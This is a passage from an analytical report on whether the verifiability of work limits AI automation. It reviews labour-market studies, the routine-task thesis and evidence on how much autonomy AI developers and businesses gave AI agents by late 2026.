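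Catalini and colleagues think AI could also remedy the problem by giving people simulated practice, which would let them gain experience faster than on the job. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether the problem occurs or whether the remedy works.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the best-known evidence on hiring, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. This pattern is consistent with the start of the missing junior loop, although technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

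In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and its estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The average could hide some harm to the youngest workers, but a general collapse in demand for this kind of work would probably have shown up in it. Both studies use data from before AI agents could work alone for days, so neither is a good guide to hiring in late 2026.

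There is more direct evidence that people learn less when AI does the routine part. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. But those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code. So juniors may be able to work with AI and still learn, if their employer gives them time to ask for explanations.

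Experienced people can lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterward. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost practice may explain part of the fall. If lost practice is a cause, an employer can't preserve the skill needed for checking just by keeping its senior staff.

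## Whether limits on automation last: routine work and tacit knowledge

For most of the history of computing, a computer could do a job only if a programmer could write down the steps as explicit rules. Machines took over this codifiable work, and people kept most of the rest. The first view expects verification to set a similar limit on AI, so it matters how long the older limit lasted and what ended it.

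Much work resisted codification because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how, and studying the theory of the motorcar doesn't teach anyone to drive. Know-how that people use but can't fully state is called tacit knowledge. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the difficulty this causes for automation "Polanyi's paradox." Programmers couldn't get a computer to do many things a child can do, because nobody could state the rules the child was following.

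### The routine-task thesis

Autor, Levy and Murnane had already built a theory of the labor market on this idea in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if people don't understand the rules well enough to write them in code. As computers get cheaper, firms use them for routine tasks in place of people. Cheaper computers also make many nonroutine tasks more valuable, so people move into that kind of work. For example, a quick search of past cases improves a lawyer's research.

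To test this, Autor and colleagues combined government examiners' ratings of more than 12,000 occupations with census and survey data on who held which jobs between 1960 and 1998. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task the work involved, on a scale where the average for 1960 was 50.

| Kind of task | Examples | Predicted effect of computers | Change in average, 1970–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
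| Nonroutine analytic | Medical diagnosis, legal writing | Help people do more | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Persuading, managing others | Help people do more | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace people | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting | Replace people | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Truck driving, cleaning | Little effect | −4.9 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s. From the 1970s on, the industries that took up computers fastest generally shifted most from routine work to analysis and dealing with people. The same industries showed no significant shift of this kind in the 1960s, so computers probably contributed to the later one. Tasks also changed within the same occupation. In 1976 the government's career handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, but by 2000 many were training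 new staff and doing research online.

Autor and colleagues estimate that these changes could account for 60–90% of the growth in demand for college graduates relative to other workers from 1980 to 1998. They call the calculation illustrative because it treats the spread of computers as a cause, although firms may have bought computers and redesigned jobs at the same time.

The examiners hadn't rated how codifiable each job was, so the researchers used stand-ins. For routine cognitive work, they used a rating of how much a job required people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards. That rating seems to reflect how measurable the work is at least as closely as how codifiable it is. A job can have a strict standard even if nobody knows the rules for meeting it, as with reading a stranger's handwriting. We therefore can't tell from the study whether computers replaced people because the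 work had known rules or because it had clear standards. With a broader set of stand-ins, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically clear only in the 1990s.

### Forecasts that held and forecasts that failed

The thesis describes bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators well. It was less accurate about what computers would be able to do next, although Autor and colleagues wrote only that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. They knew about neural networks but thought these had played little part so far.

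One of their examples of a nonroutine task was reading the handwriting on a personal check. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, had already reported that a commercial system built on neural networks was reading several million checks a day.

Another example was driving through city traffic, where the limit lasted much longer. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010, but its sister company Waymo did not reach 250,000 paid driverless rides a week until the spring of 2025. People still did most truck driving then. An employer who took the 2003 paper to mean that computers would never drive would have been wrong, but would have lost little by acting on that belief for about twenty years.

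Translation is nonroutine by the same definition, since nobody has written rules that cover idiom and context. Autor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said in 1999 that the language programs of the day failed on idioms and metaphors. Machine translation is now good enough for much ordinary use. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that translators' employment grew more slowly in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more.

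### Learning from examples

The check reader and the translation programs learned from examples, without anyone having found the rules. A network that reads digits starts with random settings. It guesses what an image shows, receives the right answer and adjusts its settings slightly. After many thousands of images, it can read digits it hasn't seen before, though nobody has told it what makes a seven a seven. Around 1990, researchers at IBM did something similar for translation, using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Their program learned which French and English words tended to appear in matching passages.

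The developer no longer has to state the method but does need many examples of work done well or, in Karpathy's version, a way to verify results. Autor discussed this way around Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and doubted that it would soon make much progress on tasks that need common sense and adaptability.

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studies a large software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. Among 5,179 staff, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14%. Novices and less skilled staff improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled staff hardly improved. The version published in 2025 reports small declines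 in quality for this last group.

The assistant was trained on past chats, with particular emphasis on those of the best staff, and several findings suggest that it passed on their habits. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. Weaker staff's wording became more like that of stronger staff. During outages, staff who had been using the assistant still resolved problems faster than they had before they started using it, so they had apparently learned from it.

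None of the best staff had to explain what they did, so this is a clear case of software picking up tacit knowledge. But the company didn't need them to explain their methods because it could already identify its best staff from records of how quickly they dealt with customers and whether they resolved the problem. The people answering customers could also edit or ignore every suggestion, so the study provides little evidence of how the assistant would have done alone.

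### Later forecasts and what happened to jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and put 47% of American jobs at high risk. They expected jobs to be harder to automate if they required handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, or social skills such as persuasion.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared these estimates with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024 for about 70 occupations. Some high-risk occupations shrank, as the forecast implied. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%. But the number of fashion and other models more than doubled, although their forecast probability of automation was 98%, and employment of forklift and similar drivers, whose probability was 93%,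 rose by 28%.

Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than the low-risk occupations. If the occupation of model is excluded, the average fall in the high-risk group is also about 6%. The forecasts therefore identified the safer occupations fairly well but didn't distinguish high risk from moderate.

The forecasts were least accurate about what AI would be able to do. Broady and colleagues also used a ranking by Microsoft researchers of how much a chatbot can help with each occupation's work. Writing, programming and customer service rank near the top, though Frey and Osborne had classed many such jobs as fairly safe. Over the five years, employment rose by 4% in the top-ranked occupations and fell by 1% in the bottom-ranked ones. These comparisons are rough, because the 70 occupations all come from the two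 ends of the Microsoft ranking and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The data also end before AI agents could work alone for days.

Job counts are a poor test of whether a machine can do a task. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on employment and wages depends largely on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the tasks that need expertise, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and wages stagnate or fall. If it takes the simple tasks, the job needs fewer people, who are more expert and better paid.

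Taxi drivers and proofreaders show the two patterns. In 2018 the United States had about two and a half times as many taxi drivers and chauffeurs as in 2000, but their wages had grown more slowly than other workers'. Satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps had made it unnecessary for drivers to know the streets. Over the same years, the number of proofreaders fell by about half, while their wages rose by 18%, compared with 6% for other workers. Spell-checkers had presumably taken over the simplest corrections. If AI takes over the measurable part of a job, the effect on the people who remain will depend on whether that part was the difficult one, as it often is in mathematics, where software can check a proof.

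### Whether verifiability will go the same way

A careless firm can ignore the limit on automating work that nobody can verify, as the fifth view expects, but no firm could ignore the earlier limit on automating work whose rules nobody could state. A firm that tried to automate that earlier kind of work got a program that plainly didn't work. With work that nobody can verify, the system may be poorly trained and its output hard to trust, but the firm still gets a market analysis or a strategy paper that it can use.

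One argument that verifiability will stop limiting automation is that judging work, like driving, relies heavily on tacit knowledge. An editor can often tell which of two articles is better without being able to say why. A reward model trained on such choices may learn criteria that experts can't write into a rubric.

Slow results may also be less of an obstacle to automation than they seem. A bank has to wait years to learn whether this month's loans were good, but it already knows how its old ones turned out, and a model can train on all of them in an afternoon. However, the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and conditions may have changed since the old loans were made. The method also needs a great many similar decisions, so it wouldn't work for mergers, because no company has made enough of them.

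Scores of how much tacit knowledge each task needs might show where people will keep an advantage. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three AI models score about 19,000 work tasks on four things that might make them easier to automate:

- trained people differ widely in how well they do the task
- many digital examples of the task exist
- the task needs little tacit knowledge
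- the human brain has little natural advantage at it

The first comes from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for humans are hard for machines. One explanation is that evolution has had so long to refine skills such as seeing and grasping that nearly everyone is good at them.

Management, science and engineering are the most exposed groups on the average of the four scores, and maintenance, farming and construction are the least. But the average hides the fact that the score for tacit knowledge tends to point the opposite way from the other three. Jobs that need years of experience are often done on a computer and produce plenty of data, so they look protected on the tacit knowledge score and exposed on the others.

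The models were also instructed to score tacit knowledge largely by training and seniority. Driving, Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge, would probably score low, while a senior lawyer's knowledge of published cases would count as tacit even though it is all written down.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index scores verification, which Schaal's does not, and executives score lowest of any seniority level on their index. Nobody has tested either index against what organizations later automated. If AI systems take over much of managers' work in the next few years, that will be evidence against verification as a lasting limit.

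The best reason to expect the limit to last in some work is that a principal must still know what it wants. People couldn't describe how they read handwriting or drove, but they agreed on what counted as a good result. Everyone could see that the image showed a seven, or that the car had arrived without hitting anything. In some hard-to-measure work, people also disagree about what counts as a good result.

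Suppose a school asks its teachers which of two lesson plans is better, and any two teachers agree only 60% of the time. If they all apply the same standard and make random mistakes, each teacher is right about 72% of the time, and the majority of a panel of nine is right about 93% of the time. A developer could train an evaluator on the panels' verdicts, and the evaluator might well be more reliable than any single teacher.

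The teachers may instead disagree because some care most about exam results and others about curiosity. Adding teachers to the panel would then only show which group is larger. An AI system could help by predicting how each plan would affect exam results and curiosity, if someone had found a way to measure curiosity. But the school would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other before anyone could say which plan the evaluator should prefer.

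## Where organizations have given AI autonomy so far

By late 2026, organizations had used AI agents long enough that the five views could be compared with what people delegate to them. AI developers are a natural place to start because they use agents most heavily and probably know the agents' weaknesses best.

### What the developers report

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a company filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share rose from the low single digits before early 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. It also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter, but cautions that even this figure almost certainly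 overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity.

The two newer figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote only 90% of the code and each engineer's output were 45 times its 2024 level, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is unlikely, since most of them now direct and review Claude's work. For handwritten code to have stayed level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is consistent with "more than 90%", but the two figures may also count different things.

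Neither figure measures autonomy, because Claude gets credit for the code whether the engineer dictates every function or sets a goal and comes back the next day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. In about 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means it did large chunks under close direction. The 26% depends on ratings of who led the work, which Anthropic's own models produced.

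Google DeepMind reports less autonomy. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI generates most of Google's new code, but human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

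Anthropic's 26% and DeepMind's 12% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much. Anthropic counts research work of all kinds, including work that people supervise, while DeepMind counts code changes and excludes those that people steer. The companies also have different incentives. A high figure helps Anthropic sell coding agents and campaign for slower AI development. DeepMind published its figure in a safety assessment, where a low figure is reassuring.

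In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, so people could still be steering most of the changes.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

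Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking quantities that can be measured without judging who led a task, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day. This hints at a shift from labor to capital, but a person may still read everything an expensive agent produces.

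### What the developers' staff kept for themselves

At Anthropic, people still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognize when an approach is a dead end. All of this is hard to measure, as the first view predicts. Much of the work that *When AI builds itself* describes Claude doing alone had a clear test of success. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. (A company choosing examples to publish will favor those with impressive numbers, so this pattern is partly a matter of selection.)

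The most autonomous example is a research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A group of agents proposed and ran all the experiments over 800 hours of combined working time. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, then left the method to the agents, much as the fourth view recommends. But the researchers presumably cared most about whether the result would transfer to full-scale models, and it didn't transfer cleanly.

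People may still choose the direction of research simply because Claude is worse at it. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgment about goals, though they may be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the results are weak evidence about who has better judgment overall. If researchers hand over more of these decisions as the models improve, without any better way to check them, that will be evidence against the trust argument.

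Anthropic is also handing over some of the checking, as the second view expects. It expects human review to become the bottleneck in its AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some mistakes that people miss. It is harder to tell from this test whether the reviewer misses the same mistakes Claude does when writing code, because people wrote the code it reviewed.

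### Agents in other organizations

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan, Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues, is the best survey of agents in ordinary business use. The researchers surveyed 306 people working on AI agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Developers had the most difficulty making agents reliable, which included checking whether their work was correct.

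These organizations wanted to check their agents' work, as the first view predicts, but they usually had a person do it and hadn't limited the agents to work that a program could grade. The survey is from 2025, before agents could work alone for days. People who agree to answer questions about their agents may also have more successful agents than average.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of what its customers' agents did. Half of the stretches of work in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. They seem to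 have switched from approving each action to watching for problems, which gives the agent more autonomy but keeps it under human supervision.

The study examined individual actions Claude took for customers who connect it to their own software. Almost half were in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from the information available to it, and Anthropic can't observe reviews that happen after the work leaves its systems.

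Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In these sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Experts may delegate more because they can tell whether the result is good, which would support the trust argument, or because they give clearer instructions.

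Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work. In the January 2026 edition, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations. People worked through the task with Claude in slightly more than half of chat use, while businesses that connected Claude to their own software mostly handed over whole tasks. Those businesses may still have checked the results, since a company can send Claude a thousand invoices and have a clerk read every answer. By the June edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI, and began publishing separate results for its agent product, Cowork.

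Adoption also varies among people who do much the same work. Of 1,260 social scientists who answered a survey in February and March 2026, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use the agents as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than others. The gender gap seems unlikely to reflect a difference in how easily the work can be checked, so habits, training and access can evidently matter a great deal even when tasks are about equally measurable.

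### Uses that don't fit the first view

Most people use AI for tasks that are hard to grade. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming made up about 4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection about 2%. The study doesn't cover companionship apps, where such conversations are the main purpose.

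These uses show that people will rely on AI without a good measure of its work, but they usually give it little autonomy. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on text the user had supplied, and the user could read the result before sending it. Someone who asks for advice also decides whether to follow it, although this is a weak check if they can't tell good advice from bad. With an AI companion, the user may be the only person judging the conversations, and can enjoy ones that do them no good.

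Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, which found that more than half involved delegating consequential tasks. This weakens the idea that people use AI only where mistakes are minor. It weakens the first view less, because a consequential task can still be easy to check. For example, a fault in a payment system can cost a company a lot of money, but the company can test whether the repair works.

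A harder case for the first view is Meta's reviews of whether new features could violate users' privacy or harm them in other ways. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The quality of such a review is difficult to measure because a harm it misses may take years to appear. The plan seems to fit the third view better, because the questionnaire makes cases uniform enough for software to decide.

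One recruitment company took a more cautious approach, letting AI conduct interviews but leaving hiring decisions to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports that the company randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with either a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and the share who started a job and were still there a month later was 17% higher. Few recruiters could write down what makes a good interview, but the company could observe who was hired and who stayed. It kept people in charge of hiring decisions even though it could eventually measure the results of those decisions.

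### Whether measurability explains the pattern better than other causes

Programming is the largest use of agents and the best example for the first view, but almost every other explanation predicts it too. Current models are very good at programming. The work is entirely digital, programmers can undo most mistakes, no law requires a license, and customers rarely care who wrote the code. Many programmers also prefer to work with AI. METR (2026) found its productivity experiment unreliable mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

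A survey of Anthropic's own engineers and researchers in August 2025 gives some direct evidence of why people delegate work to AI. Anthropic reports that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. They liked to hand over tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained, or boring, and code whose quality didn't matter much. Ease of checking was therefore one of their reasons, though the survey can't show how much it mattered. These employees also know far more about AI than most workers.

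Cases where the explanations point in different directions are more informative:

| Work | Can someone check the result? | What else could limit autonomy | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | Often, with tests | Cost of errors in important systems | Works alone for long stretches |
| Inventing a training method | Yes, by measuring the gain | Capability | Tries, with poor results so far |
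| Job interviews | Partly, after some months | Applicants' preferences | Interviews, then a person decides |
| Renewing prescriptions | Partly | Legal duty and harm to patients | Acts alone in a small pilot |
| Reviewing product risks | Seldom | Cost of errors | Decides many low-risk cases, under Meta's plan |

The second row shows that a good measure isn't enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which leading models tried to discover a technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The agents could run experiments and measure their progress, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. If organizations leave this kind of research to people, the agents' limited capability is enough to explain why.

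According to the learning argument, however, models are weak at some work because developers can't score it, so capability depends partly on measurability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models tried 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's work, including graphics and short research articles, and couldn't yet automate them. The lack of a good training score for such work may be part of the reason. Adoption data alone can't separate the effects of capability and measurability, because they show what people delegated but not what the models could have done with other training.

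Legal duty has a clearer separate effect on autonomy. In January 2026 Utah waived its rules so that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval, as Politico reported. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acted alone. Renewals were presumably just as easy to check the month before, so the change in autonomy came from the law. But the state asked for a record of checked work first, which is how Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents gain autonomy. It also excluded riskier medicines, so the potential harm from errors mattered as well.

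Digital access explains most of the difference between office work and physical work, as it does in the RL Feasibility Index. Access also varies within office work. An agent can do little for a company that keeps its records on paper, or whose security rules keep the agent out of the accounts system, even if the agent's work would be easy to check.

Customer preference seems to be a weaker limit than many people expected. When the recruitment company offered applicants a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Customer service workers and programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI in actual use, according to an Anthropic measure described by The Decoder. Klarna's customers wanted to be able to reach a person, and the company met that demand while giving its assistant more of the work. Preferences may matter more in therapy or teaching, where customers may be paying partly for a relationship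 with a person.
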